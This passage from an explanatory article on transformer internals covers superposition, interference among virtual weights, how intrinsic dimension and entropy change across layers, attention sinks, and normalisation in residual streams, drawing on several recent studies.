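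Their results for related features may carry over better. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which did no harm, while features that usually occurred together tended to get perpendicular ones. One network stored twenty features in ten dimensions, in two sets of ten whose members usually occurred together, and the directions within each set were still almost perpendicular. If language models do the same, the features relevant to one kind of text may interfere with each other much less than they would if their directions were random.

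Superposition also made the networks more vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large false signal if those inputs all overlap slightly with the same feature. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Do language models use superposition?

Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in the unembeddings of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary entry as a feature. A vocabulary is much larger than the model width d, so its vectors have to overlap unless the model leaves most tokens effectively unrepresented by giving them vectors of near-zero length. The models didn't do this, and the average squared overlap was roughly 1/d, about as low as it can be for so many vectors.

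Researchers have also connected superposition with the better predictions of larger models. In a similar toy model, they adjusted weight decay, a training setting, to control how many features the network stored. When it stored only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how common the missing ones were. When it stored nearly all of them, the loss came mostly from interference. For a wide range of feature frequencies, this loss shrank as 1/d, where d is the width of the representation, because the squared overlaps between features shrink at that rate.

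For the language models, they fitted

loss = C / d^α + constant

and got α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. An exponent near 1 means that doubling the width roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on model size.

The striking agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so finding that value doesn't show that training arranged the features in any special way. Wider models are also usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth must account for some of the improvement. They studied only the output matrix, where the features are tokens, and the middle of the stream could be organised differently.

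Evidence about the middle comes mostly from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for interpretable directions in a model's vectors. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) cite a count of about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) think it is unclear how much such findings support the theory.

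### Computing with overlapping features

To store features in superposition, a stream only has to keep them readable. A feed-forward block has a harder job, because it has to combine them into new features. It might need to detect that a text is about chess and that the current word is "bishop", for example. With A and B equal to 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, one unit can do this:

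ReLU(A + B − 1)

A unit can detect a pair of features by outputting 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so a block with one unit for each pair would have to be enormous.

Hänni and colleagues found a way to share units between pairs of features. Each unit adds up a random selection of features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active whenever at least two of its features are present. A single unit can't show which features those are, so to check for A and B together, one averages all the units whose selections include both. Suppose there are 100 of these, and three also include C. If A and B are present, all 100 output 1 and the average is 1. If A and C are present instead, only three output 1 and the average is 0.03, close to the correct value of 0.

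With n features, the number of units this takes grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. The theorem for one layer gives roughly √n units when the inputs are also in superposition, although the abstract gives a larger figure, n^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairs readable, so being able to read a combination of features from a layer doesn't prove that the model uses it.

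The small errors would grow over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce the interference. A network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit that handles about d^1.5 features at each step. They see weak evidence of such error correction in GPT-2 Small, where small changes to a vector often have hardly any effect on the output.

Adler and Shavit derived a limit on how many features a layer can compute. A network that can put n features into any order needs different parameter values for each of the n! possible orders. Its parameters must therefore hold at least enough information to tell the orders apart, which is about 8,530 bits for 1,000 features and on the order of n log n bits in general. A layer with d units and a d × d matrix has d² parameters, so if each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.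 The limit also applies to networks that make some errors, and to networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of pairs. Adler and Shavit designed a network that comes close to the limit, using about √n log n units for n features.

For d = 4,096, d²/log₂ d is about 1.4 million, though the theory leaves a constant factor open. A 4,096-dimensional space has far more nearly perpendicular directions than that, so a layer's parameters, rather than the number of directions in the stream, limit how many features it can compute.

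Averaging random units makes about n²/2 combinations readable from very few units, which seems to beat this limit. But each combination needs its own set of weights to read it, and a later layer that used all the combinations would have to store all those weights. Adler and Shavit make a related point about an earlier version of the method. They say it beat their bound because only the units were in superposition, not the inputs and outputs.

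Both pairs of results assume that features are either present or absent and that very few are present at once. Hänni and colleagues doubt whether most features in real models are that sparse. Their results also describe what happens as the number of features, n, becomes very large. In the simplest proof, the width grows as (log n)⁸. With natural logarithms and no constant factor, that is about 5 million for 1,000 features, ten times the number of feature pairs. For a million features it is 1.3 billion, far fewer than the 500 billion pairs. The proofs show that computation in superposition is possible, but not how much of it a model the size of Ministral does.

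### Following a signal from one layer to another

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suggested finding out which components communicate by multiplying the weights on either side of the stream. This may work better than looking at the stream itself if thousands of signals overlap there. For example, if a unit in layer 3 has output vector o and a unit in layer 20 has input vector w, the virtual weight between them is the dot product w · o. It gives the direct effect of the first unit on the second's input, leaving out normalisation and everything the layers in between do with the signal.

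Superposition affects virtual weights too. Suppose three early units write in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) of a two-dimensional stream, and three later units each read one of these directions. Each later unit has a virtual weight of 1 from the early unit whose direction it reads and −0.5 from each of the other two. Removing the unwanted weights while keeping the others at 1 would require a virtual weight matrix of rank 3, but a two-dimensional stream limits the rank to 2.

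For any two feed-forward blocks in Ministral, 14,336 × 14,336 = 206 million virtual weights connect the first block's outputs to the second's up-projection, and as many again connect them to its gates. Each of these matrices has a rank of at most 4,096. All 561 pairs of layers together have 231 billion virtual weights, about 27 times the model's parameter count. Hardly any of these weights will be exactly zero, because even unrelated directions have a typical cosine of 1/64. To understand the model from its virtual weights, a person has to know which ones matter.

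### Interference weights in a trained model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured this in a model small enough to examine almost completely. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained at Anthropic on English text and code. It has a stream 256 wide, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU units and no normalisation. The team replaced the units with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, taken from a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the feed-forward block. Then they multiplied out every path through the stream. The 5,120 inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

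| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| Inputs to next-token scores, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to next-token scores, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Features to next-token scores | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores, in the four heads | 104.9 million |
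| Total | 331.4 million |

The total is more than 100 times the number of parameters. These weights reproduce the original model exactly, except for the transcoder's errors, which the researchers add back separately.

Many virtual weights make no sense. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The attention heads give their highest score to "ely", and the feed-forward block gives its highest to "ATION". The model gets the right answer because "E" is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly.

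Turner and colleagues used two measures to tell useful weights from interference. One is helpfulness, the average increase in loss when they remove a weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is always harmful because it can only take probability away from the token that actually follows.

Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's score, it is

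½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much. A large weight can therefore be practically irrelevant if other paths always outvote it. This happens to "utions", whose weight is about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

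Some large weights were very helpful. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature that responds to the ends of French words had its largest weights on pieces of Arabic script. A third feature, active on line breaks in computer code, had its largest positive weights from token positions, but these were nearly irrelevant because the positions' direct effect and their effect through attention almost cancelled out.

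Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness separated them better than size did, but only at the top of the range, where nearly all the weights were helpful. In each group, the most effective weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, the two kinds were mixed. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful ones together improved the loss by about 13 times as much as the harmful ones worsened it.

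Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 7.3% |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for random guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. With 99% of the weights removed, which leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

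Most of the virtual weights can be dropped, but the rest are still too many to read. In the sample, 47.6% of weights had a positive average helpfulness. Counting only those clearly above zero still leaves tens of millions in the whole model. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping even 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the original number of parameters.

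They attribute this to the choice of components. A computation that involves many weights when described in terms of individual tokens can involve few when described in terms of groups, such as languages or parts of speech. This explanation is plausible, particularly as some of the transcoder's features were still polysemantic. But the study can't rule out that the model's computation has no short description, which would produce the same results.

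It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to larger models. The model's stream is only 256 wide, so random directions have a typical cosine of 1/16, four times as large as in Ministral, and interference may be unusually strong. The model was also still improving when training stopped, after only about 98 million tokens. On the other hand, deep models have billions of virtual weights between feed-forward blocks, which a single-layer model lacks entirely. In models with normalisation, the strength of every path also changes from token to token, so no virtual weight has a fixed effect. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight required too much computation even in this tiny model.

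Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-scale model, may have the same problem. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many virtual weights in it between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had not measured how these weights affected the model's predictions.

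## Do representations also expand and compress from the first layer to the last?

The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so any expansion or compression across depth must show up in how a set of vectors spreads through it. Researchers measure this spread in two main ways, with seemingly contradictory results. The number of dimensions in use rises in the early layers and falls later when estimated from close neighbours, but an entropy-based count collapses to little more than one in the middle layers and then recovers. Both results can hold for the same model because one token's vector can cause the collapse almost by itself.

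### Two ways to count dimensions

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to specify a position within a small region of a cloud of vectors. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two because two numbers specify any position on the sheet, even though no flat plane contains it.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator needs only distances. For each vector, one measures the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second-nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. Suppose the vectors around this point are spread evenly in k dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball with a radius t times smaller has tᵏ times less volume, so

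P(μ > t) = 1 / tᵏ

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. In 20 dimensions, this happens about once in a million. The average of ln μ works out at 1/k, which gives an estimate from n vectors:

k = n / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μₙ)

For example, four vectors with ratios of 1.02, 1.04, 1.05 and 1.10 give 4 / 0.203, or about 20 dimensions.

Matrix entropy looks at the whole set of vectors at once. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix, and let σⱼ be its singular values, which measure how far the set extends along a series of perpendicular directions. Then

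pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the vectors' total squared length, or energy, that lies along direction j. The exponential of H is an effective rank, similar to the entropy-based rank that Jha and Reagen calculated for the wide vectors, but it uses energy instead of variance around the mean. Because energy is squared length, a vector ten times as long as the others counts a hundred times as much.

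The result also depends on which vectors a researcher chooses. They can be token vectors pooled from many texts, one vector from each text, or the token vectors within a single text.

### Intrinsic dimension rises and then falls

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, traces the rise and fall back to work by Ansuini and colleagues on image-recognition networks, where it was called a "hunchback" because of its shape. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues found it in transformers that processed proteins and images instead of text.

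Mabrok measured it in six language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He pooled about 1,800 tokens from WikiText passages at each layer. In all six models, the intrinsic dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. (He calls this an hourglass, although it is widest in the middle.)

| Model | Model width | Peak intrinsic dimension | Share of width |
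|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% |
| OPT, 125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% |
| Pythia, 160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% |
| OPT, 1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% |
| Pythia, 1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% |

The peak barely changes between models with streams of 768 and 2,048 dimensions. This may partly be due to the small sample. A 20-dimensional grid with two points per side has about a million points, so 1,800 vectors cover such a space very thinly, and nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension tend to be too low when data are sparse. These models are also small and old.

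Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, found the same shape in two newer mixture-of-experts models with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 tokens pooled from a held-out corpus. In the 8B model, which has 16 layers, the estimate rose from 2.1 after layer 1 to 6.0 after layer 4 and a peak of 15.0 after layer 9, then fell to 10.4 at the end. The smaller model peaked at 14.1 after layer 7 of 12. Both peaks are a little past the middle of the network. The shape was already visible early in training.

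At the embedding, before the first layer, the estimate was 0.2, which makes no sense as a dimension. Every occurrence of a word has the same vector there, so many vectors have neighbours at a distance of zero and the estimator fails. Repeated words may also help explain the low estimates just after the embedding. If a token's nearest neighbours after layer 1 are mostly other occurrences of the same word, they will differ in only a few ways.

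Wang and colleagues also counted the directions along which the vectors entering the experts varied, in a series of similar models. They included every direction whose singular value was at least a thousandth of the largest. By that generous count, the vectors used 99.5 to 100% of the available dimensions, so we can't conclude that a stream 15 or 20 numbers wide would be enough. The cloud is more like the crumpled sheet than a flat one. Each token differs from its close neighbours in a small number of ways, but these ways vary across the cloud and together fill the space.

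### Why the peak moves

Other work from 2026 puts the peak much earlier. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using correct and incorrect answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They took one vector from each text, at the last token of the answer. The intrinsic dimension peaked at 10 to 20% of the depth. It was between 20 and 55 in the early layers and fell to between 8 and 12 in the layer where correct and incorrect answers were easiest to tell apart. (Elsewhere they describe the decline as monotonic, which doesn't fit an early peak, so its exact position is somewhat uncertain.)

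Mistral 7B was an exception because the dimension of its representations rose again, from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in the last few of its 32 layers.

Cho and colleagues used the Levina-Bickel estimator, which compares the distances to between 5 and 20 neighbours instead of two. This difference probably doesn't explain why their peak is earlier, because Mabrok applied both types of estimator to the same vectors and the two curves stayed close from layer 1 onwards. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation either, because both studies include the smallest GPT-2.

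That leaves the sample as the most likely reason. Tokens pooled from ordinary text include many kinds of words at many positions, whereas Cho and colleagues compared only the ends of short answers. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the kind of word matters. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had compared whole sequences and reported that language models pass through a high-dimensional phase. Vallisa and colleagues instead compared individual tokens within single documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words and estimated the intrinsic dimension separately for each part of speech.

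In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, prepositions peaked earliest, at layer 4. Pronouns, adverbs and determiners (words like "the" and "this") peaked at layer 9. All word classes had a peak at layer 15, and pronouns and determiners had another at layer 19. These peaks range from 14% to 68% of the model's depth. In Gemma 2 2B, nouns and adjectives peaked later than verbs and function words.

| Study | Vectors compared | Depth of peak |
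|---|---|---|
| Mabrok | Tokens pooled from many passages | Middle layers |
| Wang and colleagues | Tokens pooled from a corpus | 56% and 58% |
| Cho and colleagues | Last token of each answer | 10–20% |
| Vallisa and colleagues | Tokens of one document, by word class | 14–68% in Llama 3.2 3B |

Vallisa and colleagues suggest why the intrinsic dimension of function words peaks early. A word like "of" means little by itself, so its vector first has to accommodate many possible grammatical relations and can contract once the context has determined which one applies. They support this by showing that the intrinsic dimension often changes where tokens' neighbours change. The evidence is correlational and comes only from English, but it suggests that a single "layer of maximum dimension" is an average over several different curves, in which case changing the mix of tokens would move the peak.

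### The entropy valley

Entropy follows nearly the opposite pattern. Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that it drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. They explained this as an information bottleneck, in which a network discards irrelevant detail and keeps what it needs for its predictions.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proposed a different cause: the growth of the first token's vector. This token is usually a special marker for the start of a text. They calculated the entropy of each text's tokens separately, for about 7,500 maths problems and six models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The entropy fell abruptly at the layer where the norm (length) of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This typically happened within the first few layers, and in Pythia 410M it happened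 at layer 5 regardless of the text.

These jumps come from massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' residual vectors. Sun and colleagues described them in 2024, with values 1,000 to a million times the typical size. They also linked these activations to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of a head's attention although they carry little meaning.

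A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it uses a sink when it has nothing useful to copy. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head can put most of its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token works well as a sink because every later token can attend to it. Heads can also learn to recognise the unusual direction of its hidden state, which remains after normalisation.

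### How one vector lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a large enough first vector forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x₀, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Along the direction of x₀, the first token has all of its energy and the other tokens have some fraction α of theirs. The strongest direction in the matrix holds at least as much energy as this one, so its share of the total is

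p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

In a text of 100 tokens where the first vector has norm 100 and the other 99 have norm 1, M = 10,000 and R = 99. Whichever way the other 99 vectors point, at least 10,000 / 10,099 of the energy, or 99%, lies along one direction, even if α is zero.

Suppose those 99 vectors are all perpendicular to each other and to the first. By themselves they have an effective rank of 99, the highest possible. Including the first token lowers the effective rank to 1.1 and the entropy to 0.10, even though the 99 vectors are unchanged.

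The same example shows why intrinsic dimension can be high in the layers where entropy is low. A vector far from all the others isn't among any other vector's nearest neighbours, so adding it changes only one of the ratios in the estimate. The difference in samples can't fully explain the opposite patterns, since Vallisa and colleagues also worked within single documents and still found peaks in the middle layers.

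In Pythia 410M, the measured entropy in the middle layers was very close to the value that the theorem allows. The term αR was small, so the valley came from the first token's norm and not from other tokens aligning with it. Across the six models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. The correlation between the norm and the proportion of heads with a sink was weaker, at 0.58.

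To test the cause directly, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the massive activation from forming. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer's feed-forward block produces it, so they deleted that block's output for the first token only.

| Llama 3 8B, layers after the first | Normal | Output deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Falls to 0.02 | Stays at 0.4–0.5 |
| Heads with a sink on the first token | 85–100% | 0% |
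| First token's norm compared with other tokens | At least 100 times as large | Less than twice as large |

The paper labels its entropy values as normalised in one place and as bits in another, so values of 0.4 to 0.5 are hard to convert into a number of directions. A value of 0.02 corresponds to nearly a single direction on either scale.

Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up their massive activations in several steps. Deleting one step reduced the compression, and deleting all of them removed it. The link with sinks is less reliable, because some models kept their sinks after the entropy recovered. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance in the opposite way, starting with a large first token and shrinking the others in the early layers.

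The recovery near the end occurs because the other tokens' vectors grow and the first token's norm falls from more than 1,000 times theirs to less than 10 times. In the example with 100 tokens, lowering the first token's norm from 100 to 10 would cut that token's share of the energy to 50% and raise the effective rank from 1.1 to about 20, without any change to the other 99 vectors.

### Does the valley show that the model compresses the text?

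Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think that a few dominant directions preserve the high-level context in the middle layers while the model discards redundant detail. Their own theorem makes this hard to accept, because the dominant direction belongs to the first token, which can't attend to anything after it. If that token is a fixed start marker, its vector is the same for every text and so contains no information about any of them.

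The collapse measured in the stream hardly appears in the blocks' inputs either, because normalisation first gives all the tokens' vectors similar lengths. In the example, this rescaling would reduce the first token's share of the energy from 99% to 1% and bring the effective rank back to 100.

The ablation also supports this, because entropy stayed high once the first token's activations were no longer huge. If the other tokens had been moving into a few shared directions on their own, entropy would still have dipped. The low entropy is real, but massive activations cause it, so it is poor evidence that the model is summarising the text.

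More direct tests show that the content of the vectors does change in the middle layers, though. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify the input token from its vector. This was easy in the first layers, hardest in the middle of the network, somewhat easier again later, and then harder near the end.

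They also tested whether vectors reflect meaning more than wording. Each test case had a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many of the sentence's words but meant something else. For example, the sentence could be "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "The cat was pursued by the dog", and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". A layer passed if its vectors for the sentence and paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor's vector. When they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, performance often dipped in the middle layers. When they used only the last token's vector, performance mostly stagnated there.

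Wording and meaning were both hard to recover at 40 to 60% of the depth, close to the point of lowest entropy, so the model does not appear to be exchanging one for the other there. On MTEB, a large collection of tests for text embeddings, performance on classification, retrieval and similarity tasks also dipped in the middle layers. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though often not the very last.

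The huge first vector may have contributed to this, because it would dominate any average that includes it. But the word-identity test examines tokens individually, and its scores are low in the same layers. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in an embedding model whose entropy was roughly constant across depth. So information can become less accessible without low entropy, and the two may just tend to occur at similar depths.

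### How shape relates to what a layer is good for

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the middle layers. When they trained linear classifiers on each layer's vectors for several question-answering datasets, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model. On 32 MTEB tasks, layers in this range did 10 to 20% better than early and late ones.

This conflicts at least partly with the results of Rizwan and colleagues. The range from 25% to 75% could include good layers on both sides of a dip at 40 to 60%, but one study finds that performance declines in the late layers and the other finds that it recovers there. The studies used different models, and some of those used by Rizwan and colleagues were trained specifically to produce embeddings. Neither result supports picking the layer with the lowest entropy as the most meaningful one.

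The model's own predictions improve at later layers than the classifiers' predictions do. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the unembedding to intermediate vectors, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed nearly flat until 40 to 60% of the depth and then rose steeply. On ordinary text, perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. A linear classifier can therefore extract information about an answer from layers where the unembedding can't yet produce that answer.

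Intrinsic dimension is also only loosely related to how useful a layer's representations are. Cho and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these representations to separate correct from incorrect answers. The classifiers tended to do better on layers with lower intrinsic dimension, but dimension accounted for just 18% of the variation in performance. In Mistral 7B, they did best on layer 23, before the late expansion began.

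Wang and colleagues tested whether the measurement has practical value. They used more, smaller experts in the early layers, where intrinsic dimension was low, and fewer, larger ones in the remaining layers. Computation and parameters per layer stayed nearly the same. The average score on nine tasks rose from 51.4% for the best uniform design to 52.0% in the smaller model, and from 56.0% to 56.9% in the larger. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points.

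The gains are modest. The design has only two regions, so any rule that gave the early layers smaller experts would have produced much the same model. Still, the gains are consistent with Ikeda and colleagues' finding that concentrating feed-forward width in the middle layers helped more than concentrating it in the first layers.

### Do layers work in stages?

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing the network into four stages, based partly on how much performance fell when they deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones. In the first, detokenisation, the model combines neighbouring tokens into representations of whole words and names. In feature engineering, it adds information about those words and names. In prediction ensembling, it turns these features into candidates for the next token, and in residual sharpening it suppresses irrelevant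 features.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed three stages (mix, compress and refine), with boundaries where massive activations appear and fade. Cho and colleagues also proposed three stages, but based them on how similar their correctness classifiers were from layer to layer.

| Account | Stages, with share of depth | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Detokenisation, feature engineering, prediction ensembling, residual sharpening | Damage from deleting or swapping layers |
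| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Mix (0–20%), compress (20–85%), refine (85–100%) | Norms, entropy and attention patterns |
| Cho and colleagues | Token features (0–30%), integration of meaning (30–70%), stable correctness signal (70–100%) | Similarity of classifiers between layers |

In all of these accounts, early layers gather local context and late layers prepare the output. The boundaries between stages differ from one account to another, and each account's boundaries are based on the quantity measured. The percentages are also rough averages. For example, the massive activation in Llama 3 8B forms in the first layer, so mixing is limited to a single layer.

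To study the mixing stage, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how evenly each token spreads its attention over earlier tokens. The score was above 0.7 in the early layers and dropped abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4 when massive activations appeared. In the last layers of models with rotary position encoding, many heads attended narrowly to the current token or the one before it. Models without rotary encoding returned to broader attention, so the pattern in the last layers depends on the architecture.

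The claim that mixing halts in the middle layers is too strong. A head counts as having a sink if it gives the first token at least 30% of its attention on average, so even when every head in a layer has one, up to 70% of the attention can go to other tokens. Sinks in the middle layers were also stronger for some texts than for others, which suggests that heads switch between copying and doing nothing depending on the input. And if Meng and colleagues are right about factual recall, attention heads past the early layers have to copy information from the subject to the end of the prompt, which requires mixing.

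## Do later layers add less, and can the residual stream be redesigned?

A block's influence on a prediction depends on how long its output is compared with the stream vector it joins. Adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle turns a stream vector of length 1 by 45°, but one of length 10 by only about 6°. The stream vector's length in the last layers depends largely on where the model normalises it.

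### Normalising before or after the addition

The original transformer used Post-Norm, which normalises the stream itself after each addition. Today's standard design, Pre-Norm, normalises only each block's input. If Fₖ is block number k, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, the two designs are:

Post-Norm: xₖ = Norm(xₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(xₖ₋₁))

Pre-Norm: xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(Norm(xₖ₋₁))

Under Pre-Norm, the stream gets longer with depth. Everett analysed this for untrained networks with random weights. Every block receives a normalised input, so all outputs have about the same length, and each is nearly perpendicular to the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of k perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √k, so the fourth output is half as long as the sum that includes it, and the 64th is an eighth as long.

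Post-Norm resets the stream to the same length after every addition, so the 64th output is as large relative to the stream as the first. But deep Post-Norm networks are hard to train.

### Why shrinking contributions make training easier

Training corrects the early layers with an error signal that travels back through all the later ones. What happens to the signal on the way depends on the Jacobian of the whole network, which in a Pre-Norm network with L blocks is a product:

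(I + J_L) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

Jₖ is the Jacobian of block k, including its normalisation. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and comes from the skip connection, the path along which the old vector passes through the addition untouched. For two blocks, multiplying out gives

I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

Only the last term passes through both blocks, so only it reflects block 2 using block 1's output. This term is about as large as the others if both Jacobians are about as large as I, but only about a hundredth the size of I if they are a tenth as large.

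Everett's main point is that the signal's effective rank falls towards zero under Post-Norm but levels off under Pre-Norm. Each block loses some directions of the signal, partly through its inactive units, while the skip connection keeps them all. Under Post-Norm, every block has the same weight relative to the skip path, so each one removes more directions. Under Pre-Norm, the relative weight of the kth block falls as 1/√k, which lets the rank level off.

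Suppose the blocks' Jacobians are unrelated and the first is as large as the identity matrix I. If all 384 Jacobians are the same size, their sum is √384, or about 20, times as large as I. If the kth Jacobian is instead 1/√k times as large as the first, the sum is √(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/384), or about 2.6, times as large as I. Everett measured 14 and 2.4 in networks with ReLU, whose inactive units make each Jacobian somewhat smaller.

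She also found that the directions removed by normalisation don't explain the loss of rank. Normalisation discards a vector's length and so removes one direction from the signal, and under Post-Norm the signal can't bypass this step, but the lost directions accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank. Networks with no normalisation lost rank as fast as Post-Norm networks, because their blocks' outputs grow along with the stream, keeping the ratio between them constant, as in Post-Norm networks.

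The effective rank before training predicted which networks would learn to classify CIFAR-10 images. Pre-Norm networks kept a rank above 20% of the width and trained at every depth and initial weight size that Everett tried. Post-Norm networks dropped towards chance accuracy where the rank had fallen to 1 or 2% of the width. Because the task is easy, these results are limited evidence of how much a network gains from depth.

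A late Pre-Norm block that barely changes the stream preserves the error signal but adds little computation, and terms like J₂J₁ become negligible. In the extreme case, the network would be an ensemble of shallow networks whose results are added together. Multiplying every block's output by 1/√L, as several theoretical studies recommend, moves a network closer to this extreme. Everett notes that many leading models leave the outputs at full size, perhaps because stronger contributions help in practice.

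Post-Norm may still be usable with a modified skip connection. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained such a design with more than 1,000 layers at ByteDance, and it did better than Pre-Norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers. According to Everett, such methods work by making the block's output smaller relative to the skip path, so they also weaken each block's contribution. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary Post-Norm diverged at 192 layers and above, while Pre-Norm stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Leading models have around a hundred layers, which is below the depth where Pre-Norm stopped improving.

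### Do the late additions shrink in trained models?

Training can compensate for a long residual stream vector by making later blocks write longer vectors. According to *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), a block has to match the stream's length to overwrite its contents, which requires an output of length about √L after L outputs of length 1.

GPT-2 XL seems to do this. Researchers found in 2023 that its stream vectors grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41 of 48, an almost fivefold increase. Square-root growth would give less than threefold. The feed-forward outputs grew at a similar rate, as did the attention outputs until about layer 30, so the late additions stayed large relative to the stream. One guess is that this happens because blocks receive only normalised vectors, which makes it hard to subtract an old feature exactly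 and easier to outweigh it with larger additions.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, later found a different pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The length of each layer's contribution relative to the stream was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Attention contributions dropped the most. Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in training most models, keeps the contributions of late blocks from growing enough to compensate for the growth of the stream.

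The contributions also changed direction at the same depth. Through most of the first half, they pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that the layers were removing old content, and in the second half they pointed partly along it. Gerstner and Schütze found nearly the reverse order when they compared the input and output weights of single units. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because a unit can erase the feature it detects without opposing the stream as a whole. Csordás and colleagues also caution that superposition may make the cosine with the whole stream misleading.

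### Removing layers

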